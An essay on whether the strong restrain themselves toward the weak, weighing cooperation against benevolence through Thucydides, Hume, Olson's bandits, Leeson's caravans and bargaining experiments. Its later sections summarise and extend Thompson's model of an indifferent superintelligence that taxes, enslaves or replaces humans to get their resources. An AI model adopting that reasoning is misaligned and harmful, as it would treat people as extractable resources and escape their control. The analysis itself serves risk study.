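# Do the powerful show restraint toward the weak? Cooperation and benevolence as explanations

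## What restraint is, and how cooperation differs from benevolence

Powerful agents often have weaker ones at their mercy. Large states border small ones, settlers meet peoples with fewer weapons, employers hire people who have nowhere else to go, and humans share land with other animals. Sometimes the stronger party takes whatever it wants, and sometimes it holds back. Philosophers, historians and economists have offered two broad explanations for this restraint. One is cooperation, in which the stronger party benefits from holding back because the weaker one is worth trading with, can fight, or has allies. The other is benevolence, in which the stronger party cares to some degree what happens to the weaker one. Both explanations predict the same conduct in most everyday dealings, and they differ only when the gap in power is very wide. They also bear on a more hopeful claim, that restraint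 grows as a society matures, meaning as its technology, wealth and institutions grow together.

Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC), wrote an early and famous statement of the problem. In the summer of 416 BC, the Athenians landed more than 3,000 soldiers on Melos, a small Aegean island whose people descended from Spartan colonists and had at first stayed neutral. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to talk. Thucydides was in exile and did not hear the talks, so he wrote a dialogue reconstructing what each side had to argue.

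The Athenian envoys began by saying they would not claim a right to their empire, and they asked the Melians not to plead that they had done Athens no wrong. Questions of right, they said, arise only between equals in power. Otherwise, in Richard Crawley's translation, hosted by Fordham University, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Another English version, *Thucydides' Melian Dialogue*, translates the condition as "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel".

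That left the Melians to argue from Athenian interest alone. They said that other neutrals would expect to be attacked next and become enemies of Athens, that the luck of war might favour the smaller side, that the Spartans would come to help their kin, and that if Athens ever fell, its victims would take a heavy revenge. The Athenian envoys replied that mainland neutrals gave them little alarm, that the Spartans would not cross a sea Athens controlled, and that they were content to risk later revenge. They were worried about their own restless subjects, who would see a free Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness. The Melians refused to submit, but surrendered after a siege that lasted into the winter and some treachery inside the town. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and settled 500 colonists on the island.

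The second classic statement is a thought experiment in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". This follows from his view of justice as a set of rules about possessions that people keep because everyone gains when the rules are generally followed. We would gain nothing by keeping these rules with creatures who can never disturb us, so only compassion would restrain us.

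Hume and the envoys agree that justice depends on some equality of power. Without it, the envoys left room only for interest, while Hume expected gentleness, or at least thought that we would owe it. His own examples give little reason to expect it. Animals, he says, are plainly in the position of the imagined creatures. Europeans felt so superior to the American Indians that they imagined themselves in the same position toward them, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He adds that men in many nations reduce women to a similar slavery, although he thought that women could commonly win a share of rights through social skill and charm, which implies that they had some power.

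Adam Smith, Hume's friend, hoped that the conquered peoples might grow stronger, or Europeans weaker, until both sides were equal in courage and force. In a passage of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the Libertarian Institute quotes, he writes that the resulting mutual fear "can alone overawe the injustice of independent nations". By "alone", Smith rules out compassion as a restraint on that injustice.

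### Restraint and what only looks like it

Restraint here means leaving a weaker party something that one wants and is able to take. Much apparent mildness does not meet this definition. In 425 or 424 BC the Athenians demanded fifteen talents of silver from Melos. The Melians refused to pay, and for years nothing happened to them because the war with Sparta occupied Athens' forces. This kind of inability ends when the stronger party has forces to spare. The weak are also protected while nobody powerful knows that they exist or what they own, or while nobody powerful wants what they have. Hume observes that people do not fight over air, because each can have all he wants without taking any from his neighbour.

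Restraint also comes in degrees. The Athenian envoys offered to let the Melians keep their land if they paid tribute. An army backed the offer, but it would have left the Melians much better off than they were after what followed. Judging restraint in a particular case requires comparing what the stronger party left alone with what it could have taken.

A weaker party's leverage is whatever lets it reward or hurt a stronger one, such as goods, labour, resistance, the option of leaving, or allies. A third party is anyone outside the pair who can reward or punish the stronger agent for how it treats the weaker. The cooperation explanation is that the strong show restraint because it serves their own ends, by preserving trade, avoiding resistance, or earning rewards and avoiding punishment from third parties. The benevolence explanation is that they show restraint because they give the weaker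 party's welfare some weight for its own sake.

*Benevolence*, a 2012 entry by JoshuaFox on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, draws much the same distinction, between benevolence that serves some other goal and benevolence that is itself the goal. According to the entry, people often cooperate because they expect an immediate return, want a good reputation, want to show others that they are truly altruistic, or live in a society that rewards cooperation and punishes misbehaviour. All of these reasons depend on somebody who can reward or punish. The entry, which concerns artificial minds, concludes that benevolence that serves another goal lasts only while the two sides are roughly equal in power, which is the same condition the Athenian envoys stated.

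### Keeping the account

A simple inequality helps to keep these motives apart. It is only a bookkeeping device, with no source behind it and no claim to be a law of behaviour. The strong hold back when

V + R + S + aH ≥ G

| Term | Meaning | In the talks at Melos |
|---|---|---|
| G | What the stronger party gains by taking, after the ordinary expense of taking it | A larger empire, and proof of strength before restless subjects |
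| V | Future trade or service that taking would destroy | Tribute from a living population, one reason why the envoys preferred submission to destruction |
| R | Expected cost of the weaker party's own resistance | The Melians trusted to luck in war; the envoys thought their resources too scanty |
| S | Expected cost that third parties impose | Neutrals, Sparta and later avengers, all of whom the envoys discounted |
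| H | Harm to the weaker party | Death and slavery for those who refused |
| a | Weight that the stronger party gives to that harm | The envoys excluded appeals to right, and nobody appealed to pity |

The first three terms, V, R and S, represent cooperation, and the fourth, aH, represents benevolence. An agent with a = 0 is indifferent to the other's loss, and one with a = 1 counts it as much as a loss of its own. The value of a can also be negative, since people can want to hurt others. Hume remarks that vengeance may make us knowingly neglect ease, interest and safety.

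Suppose G is 10, V is 6, R is 3 and S is 2. Cooperation adds up to 11, which is more than 10, so even a wholly indifferent agent holds back. Now suppose the stronger party finds another supplier, which lowers V to 1, and gets better weapons, which lower R to 0. Cooperation then supplies only 3, so restraint needs at least 7 from benevolence. If the harm H is 20, a must be at least 7/20, or 0.35. If the remaining trade and the third parties also disappear, a must be at least 0.5.

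An agent with a = 0.2 spares its neighbour in the first situation and robs it in the second, although its character hasn't changed. An observer who saw only the first situation could not tell that agent from one with a = 0, or from a much kinder one with a = 0.5. Years of good treatment are therefore weak evidence of goodwill if the weaker party had leverage throughout.

Several of Hume's thought experiments set the terms to extreme values. If nature supplied everything in abundance, G would be zero. After a shipwreck or in a starving city, G is very large, and he thinks the ordinary rules about property give way. If everyone felt as much for others as for himself, a would be 1, and neighbours would share their goods freely, though a friend would refuse a service that burdened the giver more than it helped the friend. In the case of the weak creatures, V, R and S are all zero.

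V, R and S are the stronger party's expectations, and they can be wrong. The stronger party can also expect third parties to punish restraint, as the envoys expected Athens's subjects to do. This worry can be counted under G, as in the table, or as a negative amount under S, but not under both. Eleven years after Melos, the Athenians had reason to revise their estimate. Xenophon's *Hellenica* describes the night in 405 BC when they learned that the Spartan admiral Lysander had destroyed their fleet. No one slept, because they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and other small peoples. Lysander then gathered as many surviving Melians as he could and gave them back their island.

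### Looking where leverage is absent

Nobody can be confident why Sparta then spared Athens. In *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, a passage published on the ancient history website Livius, the Corinthians and Thebans wanted the city destroyed. The Spartans refused, saying that they would not enslave a Greek city that had done such great things for Greece in its time of greatest danger. They may have been grateful, but the terms required the Athenians to pull down their long walls and the fortifications of their port, give up all but twelve ships, have the same friends and enemies as Sparta, and follow the Spartans on campaign by land and sea. Athens would be useful to Sparta on these terms, which is why Thebes and Corinth objected to them. V was high, so the Spartans might have spared the city even without gratitude.

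Even if one takes them at their word, their kindness was limited. Hume distinguishes particular benevolence, which rests on services done to us, esteem or some other connection, from general benevolence, which is sympathy for someone with whom we have no connection. Athens could appeal to particular benevolence, but a weak party with no record of service can hope only for the general kind.

Parties for whom V, R and S are near zero make it possible to distinguish benevolence from cooperation, because for them the inequality reduces to aH ≥ G. If the strong want what such a party has, know that they can take it, and still don't, cooperation cannot be the reason. If they do take it, their benevolence is limited but not necessarily zero. With G at 10 and H at 20, for example, a must be below 0.5. Possible test cases include people in laboratory games who must accept whatever share of the money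 a stranger gives them, isolated peoples, and animals.

Hume doubted that anyone could settle how much benevolence and how much self-love human nature contains, because the evidence on each side is scattered and can be read in many ways. He thought it enough that there is some benevolence, "however small", which tips our preferences when everything else is equal. Cases without leverage answer part of his doubt because they remove the main rival explanation. But his minimum is very low. With a at 0.01 and H at 20, a powerless party is safe only while the gain from robbing it is at most 0.2.

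This test matters most for the claim about maturity, because the most natural version of that claim is about cooperation. Hume held such a version. He says that rules of justice begin inside the family, spread to a society of several families, and widen again when separate societies deal with each other "for mutual convenience and advantage". This is real progress for everyone it reaches, but it reaches people as they become useful to one another and gives no protection to those who have nothing to offer.

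### Where the test can mislead

When G is small, restraint can look like kindness. In Hume's world of abundance, every social virtue flourishes except justice, which nobody needs, and a visitor might conclude that the people were unusually good. A rich society may likewise leave a poor people's land alone because the land would add little to its wealth. The inequality then holds even with a = 0. Such restraint can be told apart from kindness when G rises, for instance when prospectors find ore under the land. The treatment of a party without leverage is therefore a fair test of benevolence only if that party has something the strong want.

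Concern for others may have evolved because it benefited those who had it, but Hume's reply to an older argument suggests that this would not make it self-interest. Some philosophers had held that all friendship is self-love in disguise. Hume replied that even if they could trace a kind man's concern to some twist in his self-love, the kind man would still differ lastingly from a mean one. A healthy colour in a face likewise pleases us even after we learn that it depends on tiny differences in the thickness of the skin. Hume also describes a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. No interest of her own can explain that. Her case is not strange on his account, because hunger has the same structure. It aims at food, and eating gives pleasure only because the appetite was there first.

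He wrote a century before Darwin, and his opponents derived kindness from the workings of a single mind, not from natural selection. The distinction still applies, because why a motive arose is a separate question from what the person who has it wants. If parents who loved their children left more descendants, those descendants may sincerely love their own children, with no thought of a return. In the inequality, the history of a does not change its value, but it may well affect whom a covers. Concern that spread because it was advantageous among kin and neighbours could be strong toward them and faint toward strangers, so a mother's devotion to her child is no evidence of how she would treat an outsider.

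Norms are harder to place. A norm is a rule of conduct that others expect and enforce. As long as others enforce it, its force belongs under S. But people may come to follow it even when nobody is watching, and then they act neither from fear nor, necessarily, from concern for anyone. Hume shows the difference by comparing justice with benevolence. A parent helps a child without thinking of any system, whereas the rules of property do good only when people generally observe them. A single application may do harm, as when the law takes a fortune from a generous man and gives it to a miser with the better title. A judge who applies the law in that case is following the rule, whatever he feels for the two men.

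In *Sympathy And Approbation In Hume And Smith*, Levy and Peart (2004) suggest how such a habit might protect even Hume's weak creatures. They call the difficulty the "other rational species problem" in their subtitle and find a solution in Adam Smith. On their reading, Smith treats sympathy as an act of imagination that becomes a motive only through habit. People learn to view their own conduct as a dispassionate outsider would, and they can then earn approval from those unlike them as well as from those like them. Someone with that habit might spare a creature even if it could never complain.

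In a single case without leverage, then, following a norm while unwatched can look like benevolence. Comparing several cases can distinguish the two. If people are benevolent, they should hold back more as the harm H grows, even where no rule applies. If they are following a norm, their restraint should depend on whether the norm covers the victim, and may hardly vary with the harm. The Europeans in Hume's example followed rules of property among themselves but did not think the rules covered the American Indians.

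## When sparing a weaker party pays

An agent that cares nothing for anyone else (a = 0 in the inequality) may still benefit from leaving a weaker party alone. Economists have worked out several explanations for this. Some of these explanations describe how kings and armed merchants treated people who could not stop them, and one economist has applied them to machines.

### Tribute

In the 1920s, warlords with private armies controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, suppressed bandits and defeated the large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) found it puzzling that most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, since the warlords robbed the same people year after year through heavy taxes, while the bandits soon moved on.

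Olson explains this by the different interests of the two kinds of thief. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect to lose everything produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A "stationary bandit", who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, also profits from what his victims produce next year. He gains by taking only part of their income, forbidding anyone to kill or maim them, and spending money on public order where this raises his revenue enough. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, likewise conclude that a bandit gets more by settling down and limiting his theft than by roving.

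A ruler can gain by taking a smaller share of his farmers' crop if they plant less as he takes more. Suppose they grow 100(1 − t) each season when he takes a share t, so that his tribute is 100t(1 − t). At a rate of 20% he gets 16 from a crop of 80, at 50% he gets 25 from a crop of 50, which is the most he can get in a season, and at 80% he gets 16 from a crop of 20.

He could also seize the whole crop of 50, but suppose the farmers would then never plant again. His better choice depends on his discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that he gives to a gain next season relative to the same gain now. Tribute of 25 every season is worth 25 + 25δ + 25δ² + ..., or 25/(1 − δ). He does at least as well by sparing the farmers if this total is at least 50, which requires δ to be at least 0.5.

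The same sum shows which promises a ruler will keep. If he promises to take only a share t of the crop, breaking the promise gets him the whole crop once, while keeping it gets him t times the crop every season. He gains by keeping it only if t is at least 1 − δ. A ruler with δ = 0.9 can be trusted to keep to a rate of 10%, but one with δ = 0.6 can't be trusted to keep to any rate below 40%. Light tribute encourages the farmers to plant more, which leaves him a bigger crop to grab.

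The discount factor δ reflects a ruler's security as well as patience. A ruler who cares about next season as much as this one, but has an even chance of losing power before it comes, behaves as if δ were 0.5. Olson argues that an autocrat with no reason to think about future output becomes a roving bandit again, citing the many monarchs and dictators who confiscated property, repudiated their debts or debased the coinage. Subjects therefore had a selfish reason to want their king to live long and have an heir. Olson adds that nobody can fully trust an autocrat's promise to respect property, because an autocrat can overrule any judge who might enforce it.

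The argument also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions this, citing Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who don't fit the model of a profit-maximiser. Both men ruled for decades, and millions of their subjects starved under policies that also wrecked farm output. Olson does allow that autocrats want a great deal of military power, prestige and territory, but he expects them to protect the tax base to pay for these. A ruler who wants to remake society or destroy a class of people may be willing to lose the revenue.

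Even when it works, tribute can leave people in misery. Without a ruler, the farmers in the example would grow and keep 100. Under the tribute that brings the ruler the most, they grow 50 and keep 25. He gains 25 and they lose 75, though they also work less. In Olson's general account, too, subjects pay so much that any further increase would shrink the economy enough to hurt the ruler as well. He thinks the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman emperors all taxed at about this level or above it.

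The farmers' only protection in the example is that they plant less when they keep less. If the ruler can force them to work, he can take more. Suppose guards can compel a crop of 80, the farmers need 20 to stay alive, and supporting the guards takes 10. The ruler then gets 50 a season, twice the best voluntary tribute, and the farmers have become serfs or slaves. This still counts as restraint, because he leaves them food he could take, but his interest in tribute guarantees them only what keeps them productive.

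Olson notes that hunter-gatherers have little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because captives produce too little beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. This removes one motive for attack, but a stronger group that wants the hunting grounds also has less reason to show mercy, since it loses no tribute by driving the hunters away.

The strong take less tribute when they also earn income in the economy they tax. Olson uses this to explain why a self-interested majority in a democracy would tax less than an autocrat. Suppose the ruling group earns 40% of all income and pays the same tax rate as everyone else. Heavier taxes then shrink its own earnings, and in the example its best rate falls from a half to a sixth. If it earned half of all income, it would gain nothing by taking tribute. A weaker group can therefore get a good deal of protection without anyone's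 goodwill, provided its rulers' incomes rise and fall with its own.

### Trade and credit

Trade gives the weak more than tribute does, because they receive something in return. A stronger party can also gain from trading with them, even if it is better at making everything. The standard explanation is comparative advantage, a principle the English economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Both sides can gain when each concentrates on the goods it can make while giving up the least production of other goods.

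Suppose a worker in the stronger group can make either 10 axes or 10 sacks of grain in a day, and a worker in the weaker group can make either 1 axe or 4 sacks. The stronger worker is better at both, but he gives up a whole axe for each sack he makes, while the weaker worker gives up only a quarter of an axe. Both gain if they trade 4 sacks for 2 axes. The weaker worker gets 2 axes for a day's work, where he could have made only 1. The stronger worker makes the 2 axes in a fifth of a day and receives grain that would have taken him two-fifths.

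Trading saves the stronger worker a fifth of a day compared with having no dealings with the farmer, but simply taking the 4 sacks would save him two-fifths. So although comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, the strong may still prefer theft. They will prefer trade only if theft would lose them more than it gains, for example because a robbed farmer will not grow grain next season. And if finding the farmer, agreeing on a price and waiting for delivery took the stronger worker more than a fifth of a day, he would do better to grow the grain himself.

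A bandit who is only passing through may not care about next season's grain. Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) describes how villagers in the interior of west central Africa dealt with this problem in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, came for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber to sell on the coast. The caravans had better weapons because they controlled the supply of guns to the interior, and they could rob a village and leave before anyone caught them. The villagers rarely travelled far from home, so they could neither avoid the caravans nor pursue them.

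Leeson models this as a game in which the villagers first decide how much to produce. Suppose, for illustration, that a caravan gains 10 by staying at home, 15 by trading for a large stock of goods, 20 by stealing a large stock and 6 by stealing a small one. If the villagers produce a large stock, the caravan steals it. They therefore produce only enough to live on, the caravan stays at home, and both sides miss out on the gains from trade.

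Credit solves the problem because the caravan can buy goods that do not exist yet, but cannot steal them. The villagers keep their stocks low and ask for payment in advance. The caravan hands over cloth, tobacco and alcohol, and comes back later for its ivory. Stealing on the first visit would still yield only 6. Trading on credit yields 15 after a delay, which is worth 15δ, so the caravan prefers it to staying at home if δ is above two-thirds. The villagers have a reason to deliver because a caravan they cheat will come back and take whatever it can find. One trader Leeson mentions took ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not pay his debt.

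The evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. One traveller, Paul Pogge, wrote that the middlemen paid elephant hunters in advance for a given number of tusks, then had to wait months or years for them. The villagers also soon used up what they received, so the caravan could not steal it back. A trader who was owed ivory wanted his debtors alive and well. Leeson thinks this also gave traders a reason to protect their debtors from other caravans. But in his example, some chiefs and traders had caravans plundered over a business quarrel, which shows traders taking revenge more than protecting villagers.

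Credit gave much less protection where the caravans wanted slaves. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest until they were paid for it, but they were always there to be seized themselves. Leeson finds that travellers rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major export, and mention it often in the second half, after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and of slavery in 1858. This fits his theory, but hunters and rubber collectors might have needed payment in advance even from traders who posed no threat, to support themselves during a long search.

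Villages that held much of their wealth in slaves and livestock demanded a payment before they would trade. Patient caravans paid it, and impatient ones robbed the village anyway. In Leeson's account, the payments worked like an insurance premium, compensating villages for robbery without preventing it. Credit could also endanger people. In West Africa, a different region, lenders often took human pawns as security, according to *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions* (2009), a review of markets in land, labour and capital there between about 1500 and 1900. The largest of these markets was in slaves.

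### Leaving and fighting back

The villagers might have done better if they could have moved. Leeson points out that a boycott works when the weaker party is mobile and the stronger one is not. Medieval merchants, for example, could stop visiting a city whose ruler robbed them. A boycott achieves nothing when the strong move around and the weak stay put, because bandits can rob their victims without their consent.

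People have more leverage over their ruler when they can move to another one nearby. If the farmers in the tribute example can move to a neighbour who takes 20%, a ruler who takes 50% will lose them. He does better to match the neighbour's rate, and the farmers will believe his promise to keep to it if his discount factor is at least 0.8. The option to leave therefore improves the terms of tribute and makes it less likely that the ruler will seize everything. It doesn't protect the farmers if the rulers agree not to compete, if one ruler conquers the rest, or if the ruler wants something the farmers can't take with them, such as the land itself, because he would then have to remove them if they stayed.

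People who cannot leave may still fight, and they may do better than their resources suggest. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that the poorer side in a struggle often narrows the gap with the richer one because it has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. It loses less by neglecting production and can take more from the other side.

For example, suppose one side has 80 units of resources and the other has 40. Each divides its resources between arms and production, and they split their combined output in proportion to their arms. Each side's best choice is to put 30 units into arms, which is three-quarters of the poorer side's resources but only three-eighths of the richer side's. They produce 50 and 10 units, and split the total of 60 equally. The richer side doesn't arm further because it would lose more from the drop in output than it would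 gain from a larger share.

This result depends on how much a small military advantage is worth. Hirshleifer finds that the richer side improves its relative position once conflict is decisive enough. If the larger force took everything in the example, the richer side could spend 41 on arms, beat any force the poorer side could raise, and keep the remaining 39 along with whatever the loser had produced. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models a conflict between groups whose members also fight among themselves, and finds that the paradox holds inside a group but not between groups. Resistance may therefore do more for poor people within a society than for a weak society facing a strong one. Resistance also requires access to effective weapons, which the caravans in Africa could largely deny to the weak.

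War is wasteful, so both sides should usually prefer an agreement that reflects their relative strength. The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why even rational sides may fail to reach one. One reason is that a side whose relative power is growing cannot commit itself to keeping today's bargain, because it can demand a new one once it is stronger.

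Suppose two groups dispute land that yields 100 a season. If the weaker group fought now, it would have a 40% chance of winning all the land, and the war would cost it 10. The stronger group is acquiring better weapons, so next season the weaker group's chance will fall to 10% and stay there. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an income of 100 a season is worth 1,000, so fighting now is worth 400 − 10 = 390 to the weaker group. If it waits, the stronger group need only offer it what it could get by fighting later, which is 100 − 10 = 90, or 81 discounted by one season. Even if the stronger group gave up the entire 100 this season, waiting would be worth only 181. The weaker group therefore fights, although both sides would be better off if the stronger one could commit to giving it 40 a season forever.

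The weaker group in this example is losing ground, but the problem also arises when a weaker group is catching up. A strong state may then attack a weak neighbour to prevent it from becoming a threat, because the neighbour cannot credibly promise to stay peaceful. So restraint that depends on the balance of power can break down as soon as one side expects that balance to change.

### A machine that only wants zinc

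These arguments are all about people. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), applies several of them to a superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than people in nearly every domain. In the paper's example, the superintelligence has no concern for human welfare, and its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc to make them, and people own the zinc. Thompson then removes people's sources of leverage one at a time.

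In his first case, people can still punish theft, such as by cutting off the machine's electricity. The machine buys the zinc if it expects punishment, and it should expect punishment only if people lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. In the later cases, the machine is too strong for people to punish. S is its gain from stealing everything at once, s is its gain in each period after that, and T is its gain each period from taking only part. E is its gain from buying zinc, and I is its gain from ignoring people and using its time elsewhere.

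| What people can still do | What the machine does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing costs people less than the theft |
| Move to a rival machine | Takes part of the output | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T |
| Produce less after a seizure | Takes part of the output, as a tax | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T |
| Refuse to produce until paid | Pays in advance | δ ≥ I/E |

The condition for tribute has the same form as in the farmers' example. With S = 50, T = 25 and s = 0, tribute requires the machine to have a discount factor of at least 0.5. The last case is Leeson's credit game, with a machine that has only one chance to take anything. If its discount factor is too low for it to pay in advance, it ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

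Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the machine, they have nowhere else to go, and the machine is short-sighted. He thinks the third is unlikely because a digital mind has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself, so almost all of its existence lies in the future. He expects such a machine to rule as a "rational autocrat". It might even limit its own power, for example by fixing a tax schedule, to encourage people to produce more.

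Thompson doesn't claim that life under this autocrat would be good. It might enslave people, and he argues that it would then provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over time. He thinks this incentive would protect people from pointless cruelty, but it wouldn't protect them from cruelty that benefits the autocrat, and it would give no protection to people who are too old or ill to work.

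Two of the protections also conflict. Rival machines give people somewhere to go, but they may make each machine's hold on its territory less secure, and an insecure ruler has less reason to wait for future income. Thompson's own example of how the long-term interest might disappear is a crowd of machines with weak claims to the zinc. A single unchallenged machine would have the most reason to wait, but people under it would have nowhere else to go.

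He also considers a self-sufficient machine that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, as a polluting factory might. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But the payment must be something the machine wants, and a machine that makes everything it needs more efficiently than people can has little reason to accept what they offer.

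### When replacement pays more than tribute

The tribute condition in the table relies on Thompson's assumption that T is larger than s, meaning that people who keep working are always worth more to the machine than whatever it can get after seizing everything. Under this assumption, a patient machine does better by sparing people. Thompson supports the assumption with comparative advantage. A superintelligence might make zinc better than people do, but it would leave the zinc to them because its processing power would be more useful for designing tiny machines or working on interstellar engineering. He doesn't include the option of removing the people and putting their land, materials and energy to another use.

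In the farmers' example, suppose that after seizing the crop of 50, the ruler can use the land himself and earn s from it every season.

| What the land earns the ruler in his own use, per season | Discount factor needed to spare the farmers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 25 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

Once the land is worth more than 25 a season to him without the farmers, he gains more by replacing them than by taking tribute from them, however patient he is. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands faced a similar choice in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Many evicted tenants who could still farm and pay some rent, because sheep farmers paid more.

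The cost of removing people and rebuilding may give them some protection, but patience now makes the ruler more willing to replace them. If the land would earn 30 a season in his own use, he will pay up to 30 to make the change with δ = 0.5, up to 70 with δ = 0.9, and up to 520 with δ = 0.99, because a more patient ruler gives more weight to the extra 5 he would earn in each future season. Thompson relies on a long horizon to make a superintelligence restrained, but the same horizon would make it more willing to replace people if it had a better use for their resources.

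Comparative advantage does not answer this objection, because it assumes that each party keeps its own body, land and tools. In the example of the axes and the grain, a day's trade saves the stronger worker a fifth of a day, which is worth 2 sacks to him. Suppose he could put a machine on the weaker worker's field and get a net 3 sacks a day from it. He would still gain by trading, but he would gain more by taking the field. He values the other's labour in the example because his own working time is scarce. If he can easily build more machines, his time is no longer scarce, and his output is limited instead by land, materials and energy, which the weaker worker is using.

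Better technology can therefore strengthen or weaken this kind of restraint. It helps the weak when it makes their work more productive, since they can then offer more tribute or trade, but it harms them when it gives the strong a substitute for their work. Suppose farmers can pay a very patient ruler 25 a season, and the land would earn the ruler 30 without them. Sparing them means giving up only 5 a season, so a slight concern for them could be enough. If losing the land would cost the farmers the equivalent of 100 a season, the ruler would need to give their welfare about 0.05 times the weight of his own gain. If better machines raise what the land would earn without the farmers to 80, while they can still pay only 25, the necessary weight rises to about 0.55.

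## Experiments on strategic fairness and concern for the powerless

History rarely shows whether a warlord or trader cared about the people he spared, because they usually had some leverage over him. For decades, economists and psychologists have run experiments that remove this leverage and keep everything else the same, using two simple games about dividing money.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the money is divided as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the responder cannot reject the offer. The players are normally anonymous strangers who play only once, so the proposer has no future trade to protect and only the experimenter is watching. In the inequality, V and S are therefore close to zero in both games. R, the expected cost of resistance, is positive in the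 ultimatum game and zero in the dictator game. If proposers offer more in the ultimatum game, the difference measures how much of their offer is strategic. Whatever they still give in the dictator game must come from concern or from a norm.

Koning (2011), in *An instrumental approach to deception in bargaining*, reports that responders in the ultimatum game frequently reject offers below 20% of the sum, and that proposers typically offer 30% to 40%, with an even split the most common single offer. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer the minimum. An even split might come from fairness or from fear of rejection, and results from the ultimatum game alone do not show which.

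*Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton, 1994) compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game. In the versions with a real $10 to divide, 24 pairs of students played each game. Most proposers in the ultimatum game offered half. Among the dictators, about one in five gave half and another one in five gave nothing. Their average gift was between a fifth and a quarter of the money. Fear of rejection therefore explained a good part, but not all, of the generosity in the ultimatum game.

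Later experiments gave similar results. Engel's *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011) pooled more than 600 experimental treatments, with individual data on over 20,000 decisions. Dictators gave their powerless recipients 28% on average, but about 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

### Weakening the responder by degrees

Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, changed the ultimatum game so that when the responder rejects an offer, both players still receive the proposed shares, multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1. (Suleiman called this factor delta, which would clash with the discount factor.) The game is the ordinary ultimatum game when λ = 0 and a dictator game when λ = 1, because rejection then changes nothing. Other values of λ cover the range between the two games.

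Suppose the players have 10 to divide, every responder accepts an offer of 5, and half reject an offer of 2. A proposer who offers 5 always keeps 5. The table shows what happens if he offers 2 and tries to keep 8.

| λ | Proposer's payoff after a rejection | Responder's payoff after a rejection | Proposer's average payoff from offering 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
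| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

A selfish proposer offers 5 while λ is below 0.25 and 2 once it is higher. The responder may still be angry enough to reject a low offer as λ rises, because rejecting it also costs less. Rejecting an offer of 2 costs the responder 2 in the ordinary game, where λ is 0, but only 0.2 when λ is 0.9. Each unit the responder gives up always destroys 4 of the proposer's. But the proposer's total loss falls from 8 to 0.8, so the proposer has less reason to care about a rejection.

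At λ = 1, a purely selfish proposer offers nothing. A proposer with some fixed concern for others should lower his offers as the responder weakens, but not below the level his concern supports. Under either assumption, the responder should not get more when he loses his remaining power.

In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) ran bargaining games that varied the balance of power between proposer and responder. Offers fell as power shifted toward the proposer, but rose when the responder was completely powerless. They explain that proposers treat a responder who can still do a little damage as an opponent, but feel socially responsible for one who can do none. Responders preferred more power to less and wrongly expected to do especially badly with none.

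*Strategy and Fairness in Social Decision Making: Sometimes It Pays to Be Powerless* (van Dijk and Vermunt, 2000) varied whether responders knew that the chips being divided were worth more to the proposer than to them. In the ultimatum game, proposers exploited responders' ignorance by making offers that only looked fair. They did this much less in the dictator game, where responders could not reject the offer and proposers therefore had no reason to appear fair.

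Hiding information from responders also shows how proposers differ. As Koning explains, a proposer who wants a fair result will offer it even to someone who can't judge it, while a proposer who only fears rejection will not. Offers to uninformed responders are lower, but still well above the minimum. In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) found that the people who used fairness strategically were mainly self-interested. A group's average offer therefore combines offers from some proposers who respond mostly to R with offers from others who would have behaved much the same without it.

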